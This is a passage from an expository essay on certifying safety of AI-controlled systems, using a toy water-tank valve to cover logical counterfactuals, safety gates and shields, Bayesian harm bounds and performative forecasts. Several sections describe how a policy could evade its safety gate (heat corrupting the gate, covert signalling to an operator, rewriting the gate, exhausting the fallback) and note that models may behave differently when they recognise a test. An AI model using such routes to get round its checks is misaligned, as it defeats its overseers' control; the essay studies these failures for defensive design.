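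Another proposal was to judge conditionals by the length of their proofs, and to distrust a conditional if the easiest way to prove it is to show that the agent won't take the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent whose proof search would trivially succeed if its theory were inconsistent. The agent would then take a particular action and get a payoff of 0. The conjecture therefore implies that taking this action would give a payoff of 0. As in Troll Bridge, this confuses the consequences of the action with the consequences of an inconsistent theory.

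### Random exploration

A simpler remedy is for the agent to take each action at random with some small probability $\varepsilon$, so that it can learn from experience what each action does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a separate case and fail to apply what it learns to its other decisions.

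The main objection is that an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might face an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

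In a worse version of the tank example, random exploration misleads the program about whether shutting the valve is safe. The upstream machine again sends 2 units when its copy of the valve program shuts the valve, and none otherwise. At level 9 the program normally opens the valve, but it shuts it at random 1 percent of the time. If the copy randomizes independently, only 1 percent of the program's exploratory shutdowns cause a spill. The program may learn that shutting the valve is fairly safe and make it the normal action to save water. The copy then shuts its valve 99 percent of the time, so nearly every shutdown at level 9 causes a spill.

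Sharing the random choices between the program and the copy would give the right estimate. A commenter on Slepnev's essay proposed random actions to make the conditionals meaningful. Slepnev replied that different copies would need correlated randomness, which isn't very realistic.

Exploration can also cause direct harm. A random shutdown at level 9 can spill the tank, and no one would want to learn that an action is catastrophic by taking it.

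An environment can also detect exploration and punish it. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a troll that does this to a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from rewards. If the agent starts out expecting the bridge to be dangerous, it may never learn otherwise. He regards this as less severe than Troll Bridge proper, because a reinforcement learner that started out optimistic enough would cross and keep crossing, while a logical agent reaches its pessimistic conclusion whatever it believed at first.

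### Causal intervention

The remaining remedy is to use a causal model, which cuts the link between the agent and its action, sets the action directly and works out the effects, rather than deducing what follows from the fact that the agent acts. In the five-and-ten problem, this means replacing `A()` with 10 wherever it occurs in `U`, which gives a payoff of 10. The calculation never uses the agent's code, so a proof that the agent does not take the 10 cannot change the result.

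Choosing where to cut is harder when the world contains more than one copy of the agent. Slepnev's main example is Newcomb's problem. The first box contains \$1,000. The second contains \$1,000,000 if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only the second box, and nothing otherwise. The program for this world calls `A()` once for the prediction and once for the choice. If we replace both calls, taking only the second box pays \$1,000,000 and taking both pays \$1,000. If we replace only the choice, taking both boxes always pays \$1,000 more than taking only the second.

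The program text doesn't determine which replacement is right, and an agent generally won't receive a description of the world with its own copies marked. A commenter on Slepnev's essay suggests replacing the agent throughout the world with an equivalent one that $S$ can't analyse, but concedes that if we could find every instance, we would already have solved the problem. Demski and Garrabrant also regard separating the agent from the rest of the world as most of the work. For a valve in a pipe, engineers have usually made this separation already, unless something upstream predicts the valve.

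Asking about an intervention can also yield a clear answer about the wrong situation. To keep a question-answering system from influencing events, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes asking it what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, for example because someone deleted the answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that this premise is false once someone has read the answer. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

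### How model checkers detect vacuous passes

Hardware and software engineers routinely deal with vacuous truth. A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a model. When a property fails, the checker can show a run that violates it. But as Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, most checkers give no comparable evidence when a property holds, even though a pass may hide an error.

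Suppose engineers check the property "whenever the level passes 9, the alarm sounds in the next step". If the valve program keeps the valve contract, a tank that starts at or below 9 never passes 9. The property therefore holds even if nobody has connected the alarm.

To detect this, the checker replaces "the alarm sounds in the next step" with a statement that is always false. The property now states that the level never passes 9. It still holds, so the original pass did not depend on the alarm. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe a pass as vacuous whenever the property can be strengthened and still hold. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient method for a restricted set of properties, which Kupferman and Vardi extended to more expressive ones.

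A vacuous pass often, but not always, points to a mistake in the model, its environment or the property. Here the engineers want the level to stay below 9, but they would get the same warning if someone had typed an inflow bound of 0.2 instead of 2, so a person has to check the reason. They also learn that the alarm needs a separate test, since it matters most when the inflow exceeds its assumed bound.

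We can add the same test to the blocking gate, so that it ignores a proof of $a \to H$ if it can also prove, with a slightly larger search limit, that the action won't happen. Suppose the proposed action is harmless and $S$ has a short proof of this. A spurious proof of harm would then also give a proof that the action won't happen. The gate would ignore the proof of harm and carry out the action, so $S$ would have proved something false. Therefore, if $S$ is sound, there is no spurious proof of harm, and the gate allows the action.

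If $S$ has a genuine proof of harm, the gate correctly blocks the action. But a proof that the gate will block the action is also a proof that the action won't happen, and if the gate found such a proof, it would let the action through. The engineers can therefore certify this gate only with a proof too long for the gate to find, or in a system stronger than $S$.

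## Keeping the policy outside the world model

The spurious proofs about the \$10 bill and the blocking gate all start from a description of the program that makes the choice. An action-conditioned model, such as the function $m$ in Definition B.1, contains no such description. It takes an action as input and returns the consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise require the world model to answer queries about what would happen as a result of a given output from the AI system. For the tank, the model returns 9 to 11 as the levels that can follow if the valve is shut at level 9, even if no program ever shuts it there.

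Learned world models usually have the same form. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey, write it as

$$p(z', o', r, c, d \mid z, a).$$

Here $z$ is the model's summary of the past and $a$ is the action. The outputs are the next summary $z'$, the next observation $o'$, a reward $r$, a safety cost $c$, and events $d$ such as the end of the run. The policy doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the model's accuracy, because some policy generated the training data. A model trained only on records of the careful valve rule has no data about a shut valve at level 9.

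### What happens after the action

An action-conditioned model covers one step at a time. Shutting the valve at level 8 raises the level to at most 10, and whether the tank then spills depends on the next outflow. A verifier therefore has to account for later actions.

One option is to assume a fixed policy for later actions. For example, shutting the valve at level 8 is safe if the careful rule takes over afterwards, since the next level is at most 10 and the one after that at most 9. This gives precise answers but makes the model closed-loop. The answers stop being valid when someone updates the program, and the circularity returns if the later policy consults the verifier.

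A verifier could instead require safety under all possible later actions. It would need no information about the policy, but the requirement is usually far too strong. With the valve shut and an inflow of 2, even an empty tank passes 10 within six steps, so no current action is safe under every possible sequence of later actions. The approach works only where the physical design limits the damage, for example if the tank has an overflow pipe that carries 2 units per step.

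The most useful approach is to require that a safe way to continue always remains available. The verifier proves in advance that one simple fallback policy keeps the system safe when it starts from any of a certain set of states. A gate then permits an action only if the action leads to one of those states, and switches to the fallback whenever it rejects an action.

### The tank gate

In the tank, the fallback is an outflow of 3. At level $x$, the gate permits a proposed outflow $u$ only if

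$$x + 2 - u \le 10.$$

Otherwise it sets the outflow to 3. Suppose the level starts at or below 10. We can show by induction that it never exceeds 10:

- If the gate permits $u$, the next level is at most $x + 2 - u$, or 0 if that is negative. Both are at most 10.
- If the gate rejects $u$, the next level is at most $x + 2 - 3 = x - 1$, or 0 if that is negative. Both are at most 9.

Either way the next level is at most 10, so the same argument applies again at the next step.

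The proof does not depend on where $u$ came from. The policy may be a neural network, a random number generator, or a program that runs the verifier on itself and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The gate checks an inequality about water, so nobody has to assume that whatever the policy proves is true.

The general version needs a set $K$ of safe states and a fallback that leads from any state in $K$ only to states in $K$, whatever the environment does within the model. Such a set is called a safe invariant. A gate that permits an action only when every possible next state is in $K$ keeps the system in $K$ for ever. For the tank, $K$ is the set of levels up to 10.

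The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will be useful. If the gate rejects every proposal, the valve stays fully open and the tank may run dry, which would be a poor fallback if the tank supplied a fire brigade. A good fallback also has to exist. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which can safely come to a halt. An equivalent is much harder to name for an AI system that manages a hospital or a power grid, where stopping can itself do harm.

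### Shields, barrier functions and slow valves

Researchers have developed this idea under several names. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, a shield is a component that uses a model to work out which actions keep the specification achievable and blocks the rest, as the tank gate does on a very small scale.

Control engineers often use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger. For the tank we can take $b(x) = 10 - x$. The controller may choose any outflow for which the worst-case next level $x'$ satisfies

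$$b(x') \ge (1-\gamma)\, b(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the tank gate. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it becomes $u \ge x/2 - 3$, so the valve may stay shut up to level 6, must release at least 1 unit at level 8 and must release at least 2 at level 10. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the valve open earlier and more gradually.

Model predictive shielding helps when the invariant set is hard to write down. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by the fallback. It allows the action only if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a state already known to be safe under the fallback.

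Suppose the slow valve can still open by only 1 unit per step but can shut at once. The fallback is now to open it as fast as possible. If the program shuts the valve at level $x$ and the fallback then takes over, the outflows are 0, 1, 2 and 3. At the maximum inflow the levels are $x+2$, $x+3$, $x+3$ and $x+2$, so the shield can permit a shut valve only up to level 7. By the same calculation, it can permit an outflow of 1 up to level 9, and outflows of 2 or 3 up to level 10. The shield therefore prevents the program from shutting the valve at level 8, which a guard that looks only one step ahead allows.

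Each of these methods depends on a model. Delgrange points out that probabilistic shields and neural certificates (trained networks that can serve as barrier functions) either rest on strong assumptions or don't scale to large problems. The assumptions are that there is an accurate explicit model of whatever affects safety, or that the dynamics are fully known and differentiable.

### When the model may be wrong

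One precaution is to give the fallback weaker assumptions than the rest of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch this for a self-driving car. Monitors check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, using a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions.

For the tank, suppose the gate keeps the level at or below 9 instead of 10, which leaves one unit of spare capacity to cover the delay in detecting excess inflow. If the inflow unexpectedly reaches 3, the level rises to at most 10 in that step. A monitor detects the excess and switches to the fallback, which releases 3 units per step, so the level can't rise further while the inflow is at most 3.

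When the engineers have several theories of the world and don't know which is right, they can bound the risk of an action by consulting the more plausible ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove such a bound. Each theory $\tau_i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$, and the observations $Z_{1:t}$ turn it into a posterior probability. List the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Call the resulting set $I^\alpha$. Let $\tau_{i^*}$ be the true theory, $x_t$ the situation together with the proposed action, and $H_t = 1$ the event that harm follows. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

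$$P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, \tau_{i^*}, x_t) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H_t = 1 \mid Z_{1:t}, \tau_i, x_t)$$

for all times $t$ and all $x_t$ at once.

The proof is similar to the one for the anytime-valid betting test. The inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never does, the true theory's posterior stays above $\alpha$, so the true theory remains in $I^\alpha$ and is included in the maximum.

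For example, suppose three theories about the inflow have equal priors and current posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If the valve stays shut, the chance of a spill is 0.001 under the first theory, 0.2 under the second and 0.9 under the third. With $\delta = 0.2$ we can choose $\alpha = 0.05$, which keeps only the first two theories and gives a bound of 0.2. The ordinary Bayesian average is about 0.035. If the engineers want 99 percent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0033, which keeps the third theory and raises the bound to 0.9.

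The inequality holds for every $x_t$ at once, so a policy can't find an action for which the bound fails. This protection may disappear if a neural network only estimates the bound. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, and Bengio and colleagues list loopholes in a learned risk estimator as an open problem. The world model is also less separate from the policy than in the tank gate, because each theory in Bengio and colleagues' main example describes both the environment and the behaviour policy that generated the data. Each theory gives transition probabilities only for actions with positive probability.

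Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game with ten possible actions per step, in which any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. They averaged results over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of harm was one half. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when it accepted a risk of up to 0.1 per action. If every action carries that risk, the chance of an explosion over 25 steps is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93 percent. The tank gate avoids this accumulation because its risk per step is zero in the model.

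The bound also requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior, which is hard to arrange in a world that contains the agent. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Vanessa Kosoy explains that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and the agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. She treats this as a case of a more general problem, that the true environment may be missing from the list. To address it, she proposes infra-Bayesianism, which represents some beliefs as sets of probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst case over the set.

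*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares an infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian ones. The agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, which give a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever occasionally loses the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent considers the worse of the two possibilities, that the world is risky or that it isn't, without assigning a probability to either.

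When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that correctly expected this did equally well, but one that believed only 1 percent were risky had a rate of 65 percent. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6 units relative to the best policy, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, though, while the Bayesian agent's rate was 1.5 percent. These problems are tiny and have no changing state, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't show how large it would be in a realistic system.

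### Effects that bypass the valve setting

The tank proof covers every outflow from 0 to 3, but it doesn't cover everything the controller can do, because a computer also takes time to run, gives off heat and shares hardware with other programs.

The timing problem is the easiest to fix. If the valve keeps its last setting until a new proposal arrives, a program could shut it at level 8 and then send nothing. The proof depends on a proposal arriving in every step, and the engineers can make it valid again by treating a late proposal as a rejected one.

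Heat is harder to deal with. If the gate shares a board with the policy, a program can propose an outflow of 3 at every step, which always passes, while running its processor at full load. The heat could then corrupt the gate's stored limit, just as heat from the valve motor corrupted the careful rule's threshold.

A listed action can also have an effect that the model omits. At levels up to 8 the gate permits any outflow, so a program could vary the outflow slightly to send a message to an operator downstream. If the message persuades the operator to open a second supply pipe, the inflow bound no longer holds, even though each outflow was safe for the water level when the gate checked it.

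Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many failures of complex systems to engineers drawing the system boundary too narrowly. Every component may then work as specified while an interaction they left out causes harm. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. This is evidence that a list of an AI system's possible actions can be incomplete.

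Engineers can enlarge the list. For the shared board, they could make the action a pair $(u, w)$, where $w$ is the processor load, and add the gate's temperature to the model. Or they could move the gate to separate hardware. Either change closes a known channel, but the theorem still assumes there are no others. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more ambitious proposal, in which sensors, memory and processors come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, and a protocol is guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. That would replace part of the assumption with evidence about the hardware.

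The records that the checker relies on need the same protection. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which $H_t = 1$ means that harm occurred with one in which it means that someone recorded harm. They make identical predictions while the recorder works, so data can't distinguish them. If the recorder fails, later data favour the wrong theory. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are likely to remain in $I^\alpha$ until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) uses causal diagrams to show when interfering with the reward process would serve an agent's goals, and describes design principles that remove this incentive.

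### Changes to the policy, the gate and the fallback

The policy can rewrite itself every minute without invalidating the tank proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the policy's code. The proof fails if the new program can bypass the gate and control the valve directly, or if it can change the gate.

Adding "install gate $g'$" to the list of actions brings such changes into the model, but the Löbian obstacle returns if $g'$ permits whatever it can prove safe in the verifier's own formal system. The proof still depends on the gate, even though keeping the policy outside the world model has made the policy irrelevant to the proof.

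An action can also disable the fallback without changing any code. Suppose the valve jams after 1,000 changes of setting. While the water is low, a program can pass every check while alternating the outflow between 0 and 1 until no changes are left. The valve may then be stuck at 0 as the water rises. The safe invariant has to include the number of changes left, and the gate must always keep one in reserve to open the valve fully. The tank stays safe if the valve remains fully open.

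### When the world responds to the policy

An action-conditioned model assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever policy chose it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies what happens when this is false. Suppose a driverless car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which to expect. Careful driving will probably look better. But if all such cars are known to be careful, other drivers may cut them off more often, making careful driving slower and reducing its safety benefit.

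Bell and colleagues represent this by letting the next state and the reward depend on the policy $\pi$ as well as the state $s$ and action $a$, so the transition function is $T(s, a, \pi)$. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the probability $p$ that the agent takes only one box. Taking one box pays $10p$ on average, and taking both pays $10p + 5$. For any fixed policy, taking both is therefore better by 5. The policy as a whole earns

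$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

An agent that learns the value of each action separately can't settle on taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given that policy. They prove that a value-based learning agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its value estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the action it estimates to be best. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. In other problems, some common learning algorithms never converge, so a certificate for the agent's policy may stop applying as the agent keeps learning.

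Policy-dependence can break the tank gate too. Suppose an upstream station reads the valve program and sends up to 4 units per step to any tank that always opens its valve fully at level 7 or above, because such a tank seems to have spare capacity. Other tanks receive at most 2. If the policy always proposes an outflow of 3 at level 7 or above, the gate permits it, the station sends 4, and the tank eventually spills. The careful rule remains safe because it keeps the valve shut at level 7.5, so its tank receives at most 2 units.

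Setting the inflow bound to 4 for every policy would make the model correct but useless, since the valve can release only 3 units. To certify the careful rule, the verifier must use the fact that the station responds to that rule. If the station simulates the program at levels that never occur, the inflow depends on the program's hypothetical behaviour. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes using such environments as tests, because an agent usually needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well in them.

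### An infra-Bayesian reply

*Belief functions and decision theory* describes how infra-Bayesianism can represent a policy-dependent world as a set of ordinary action-conditioned environments. The set contains one environment for each policy that a predictor might foresee, with the prediction already fixed. Each environment also includes a special outcome called Nirvana, which counts as infinite reward and occurs if the agent departs from the predicted policy. The agent judges its own policy by the worst environment in the set.

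Aryal and colleagues use a Newcomb problem in which the visible box holds 1 unit and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the visible one. For a perfect predictor, the construction gives these values:

| Agent's policy | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | 1 | 1 |

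A wrong prediction brings infinite reward, so the worst case is always the correct prediction, and the agent takes one box. Each column is a model that takes only the action as input, so the policy and the model stay separate within each environment.

We can adapt this to a safety proof. For every program the station might have read, and every inflow it would send in response, the verifier shows that either the actual program differs from the predicted one or the level stays at or below 10. This statement is deliberately vacuous when the prediction is wrong. The proof certifies the careful rule if the station always reads the current program. But suppose the engineers replace an always-open program with the careful rule and the station keeps using its old copy. The station then sends up to 4 units per step and the tank spills, even though the proof is valid.

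Aryal and colleagues treat fallible predictors by letting the agent's beliefs depend on its policy directly. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor has accuracy $q$, the chance that it predicts one box is $p(2q-1) + 1 - q$, and the expected reward is

$$10\bigl(p(2q-1) + 1 - q\bigr) + (1-p).$$

This increases with $p$ exactly when $q > 0.55$. In simulations, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it did not need to learn how the predictor worked. An engineer who certifies the valve program would likewise have to know how the station responds to each program and how often it is wrong.

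## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The upstream station responds to the valve program itself, but other people and machines may respond to what a verifier publishes about it. Responses to a published forecast are easier to analyse, because a forecast of a yes-or-no event is a single number. Suppose that each morning a control room announces a probability $p$ that the tank will overflow that day, and people act on the announcement. Let the reaction function $g(p)$ give the true probability of an overflow after they act. The forecast is correct if $g(p) = p$, that is, if $p$ is a fixed point of $g$.

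### Four reactions to an overflow forecast

Suppose the operators upstream reduce the inflow in proportion to the forecast $p$, so that the true probability is $g(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$. A forecaster who ignores this reaction will announce 0.6, and the true probability then drops to 0.3. Announcing 0.3 instead raises it to 0.45. The forecast 0.4 is correct, because $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. So a self-defeating forecast, which makes the event it predicts less likely, can still be accurate.

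Now suppose a single operator opens a spare drain if the forecast is 0.3 or more and otherwise does nothing. Then $g(p) = 0.6$ for $p < 0.3$ and $g(p) = 0.05$ for $p \ge 0.3$. Forecasts below 0.3 are too low and forecasts of 0.3 or more are too high, so no forecast is correct.

In a third case the reaction makes an overflow more likely. Several firms send water through the tank, and each expects the pipe to close after an overflow. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, they all hurry to send their water before that happens. Let $g(p) = 0.05$ for $p < 0.5$ and $g(p) = 0.9$ for $p \geq 0.5$. Both 0.05 and 0.9 are then correct forecasts, because the tank overflows on one day in twenty if the forecaster always announces 0.05 and on nine days in ten if the forecaster always announces 0.9. The forecaster's choice largely decides whether the tank overflows, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either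 number.

Finally, the policy may read its own certificate. Suppose the valve program saves water by opening the valve later whenever its certified probability of overflow is below 0.01. The true probability is 0.03 when the program opens the valve later and 0.001 when it doesn't. A certified figure of 0.001 is therefore accurate only until the program reads it and starts opening the valve later. Language models can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary use at rates above chance. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also be reacting to its assessment.

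No exact forecast is correct for this program, but a certificate usually states an upper bound $p$, which is correct whenever $g(p) \le p$. The bound "at most 0.01" is correct because the program stays careful when it reads that certificate. If the specification requires at most 0.005, no certificate that the program reads can correctly state that bound, even though the program would easily meet the requirement if it read no certificate.

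A verifier can't assume that rounding a published bound upwards is safe if people will act on the rounded figure. In the case of the hurrying firms, announcing "at most 0.1" keeps the probability at 0.05, so the bound is true. Announcing "at most 0.6" makes a logically weaker claim, but it sets off the rush and pushes the probability above 0.6, so that bound is false.

### When a public forecast can stay correct

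Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that reactions of this kind make economic forecasting impossible. Two papers gave a formal reply in 1954, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may lead voters to back the likely winner or the underdog. Both papers concluded that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, provided that the reaction function is continuous.

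For a single probability, the proof is short. Since $g(0)$ is at least 0 and $g(1)$ is at most 1, the difference $g(p) - p$ is at least 0 at $p = 0$ and at most 0 at $p = 1$. If $g$ is continuous, the difference must therefore equal 0 at some $p$, and that $p$ is a correct forecast. Fixed-point theorems extend this to forecasts with many outcomes. The conclusion doesn't hold for the operator with the spare drain because $g$ jumps from 0.6 to 0.05.

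Critics have questioned whether continuity is a fair assumption. Votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't vary continuously with a forecast. This matters little in a large electorate, where the steps are tiny. Similarly, if a great many operators had different thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, $g$ might fall almost smoothly from 0.6 to 0.05 over that range. If the fall were linear, the correct forecast would be about 0.307. Continuity is harder to justify for machines than for crowds, because a single program that tests whether $p \ge 0.3$ changes its response abruptly at that threshold.

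Another objection is that a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If only half of the worried operators in the first case believe it, the reaction function becomes $0.6 - 0.25p$ and the correct forecast moves from 0.4 to 0.48. If the forecaster still announces 0.4, the true probability will be 0.5.

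Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each error. If a significant share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is that people may not believe the forecaster. The firms that hurry to use the pipe are trackers, so a forecaster they ignore can't make the forecast of 0.9 come true.

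In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction relies on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 argument shows that reactions to a forecast don't always prevent it from being correct, but not that correct forecasts are generally available.

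### What retraining converges to

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function can announce a forecast, observe what happens and adjust. Machine-learning engineers do this when they retrain a model on data collected since its release. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the first general theory of this practice. In the paper, a prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank estimates that a borrower will probably default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

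Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss, or error, on a data point $z$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would itself produce:

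$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

The data stay fixed during the comparison in the first formula but change with the model in the second. Under the second formula, a model can therefore also do well by making the world easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the model predicts a chance of heads of $0.5 + \theta$ for one type of coin, and the true chance is $0.7 + 0.2\theta$. (For a second type, the model predicts $0.5 - \theta$ and the true chance is $0.3 - 0.2\theta$.) The stable model, with $\theta = 0.25$, correctly predicts 0.75 for the first type, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model, with $\theta = 1/3$, predicts 0.833 when the true chance is 0.767, but its expected squared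 error is lower, about 0.183, because overstating the chance makes the coin more predictable.

Retraining leads towards stability, under conditions that Perdomo and colleagues state exactly. The loss must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $\gamma$. It must also be $\beta$-smooth, so that its gradient changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data. Finally, $\mathcal{D}$ must be $\varepsilon$-sensitive, which means that a change of size $s$ in the parameters shifts the distribution of the data by at most $\varepsilon s$. If

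$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Without any one of these assumptions it can fail. With a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, for example, retraining can jump between two extreme models for ever, however weak the reaction is.

For the overflow forecast, the model is the number $p$. With squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute slope of $g$, so the condition is that this value stays below 1. In the first case the slope is $-0.5$. Starting from 0.6, the successive forecasts are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, each half as far from 0.4 as the one before. For the crowd of operators with different thresholds, the slope is $-2.75$ around the correct forecast of 0.307. Ordinary retraining doesn't find that forecast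 even when it starts at 0.3, and the forecasts soon alternate between 0.05 and 0.6.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. For example, if the crowd's forecaster moves only a quarter of the way towards the latest observed frequency each time, a forecast that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.3, then 0.306, and then settles at 0.307.

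The firms sharing the pipe pose a different problem, because retraining always converges but the result depends on the first forecast. A first forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.05, and a first forecast of 0.7 leads to 0.9. After that, the data always match the forecast, so monitoring the forecaster's accuracy wouldn't reveal that a different forecast would have kept the tank safe.

### Random forecasts without continuity

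*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the continuity assumption by letting the forecaster randomise. The method uses an online forecasting algorithm, which keeps its average error small even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. The forecaster runs the algorithm for $n$ rounds in the real world and saves the prediction rule from each round. For each later forecast, the forecaster picks one of the saved rules at random.

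A list of tests defines success. Each test $c(x,p)$ takes the circumstances $x$ and the forecast $p$ and returns a weight between $-1$ and 1, and the forecaster passes if the weighted average of outcome minus forecast is close to 0. For $m$ tests that vary continuously with $p$, Perdomo proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every average is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log m + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

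With 100 tests, $\delta = 0.05$ and a million rounds, the error bound is about 0.02. With 10,000 rounds, or 27 years of daily forecasts, it is about 0.21. That is too loose for most safety purposes, although the actual error may be much smaller.

Randomising gives the operator with the spare drain a forecast that is right on average. The forecaster announces 0.29 on about 45 percent of days and 0.30 on the others, so the average forecast and the overall frequency of overflow are both about 0.295. But the tank overflows with probability 0.6 on the days when the forecast is 0.29, and with probability 0.05 when it is 0.30. A test that varies continuously with $p$ gives nearly the same result for both forecasts, although the operator opens the drain only at 0.30. This matters for safety because the forecast is far too low on the days when the drain stays closed.

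Perdomo's main warning is that a forecast can pass these tests and still be very inaccurate. In his example, $g(p)$ is $p + 0.01$ up to 0.5 and $p - 0.01$ above it. Randomising between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes every bounded continuous test to any desired accuracy, yet its squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could produce. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. He concludes that a good predictor should also steer events. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) had already argued that stable models can be far from optimal and developed methods for minimising the loss directly.

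This advice seems dangerous for a safety forecast if the only goal is to minimise squared error. In Perdomo's example, 0 and 1 are equally good forecasts, although one makes the event almost impossible and the other makes it almost certain. If the event is a flood, whether it happens matters more than any gain in predictability. Perdomo recognises that the choice of loss should reflect broader goals, and a loss could include the harm from a flood. But the forecaster would then prefer some real-world outcomes to others, which some safety researchers want to avoid.

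### What a reward for accuracy encourages

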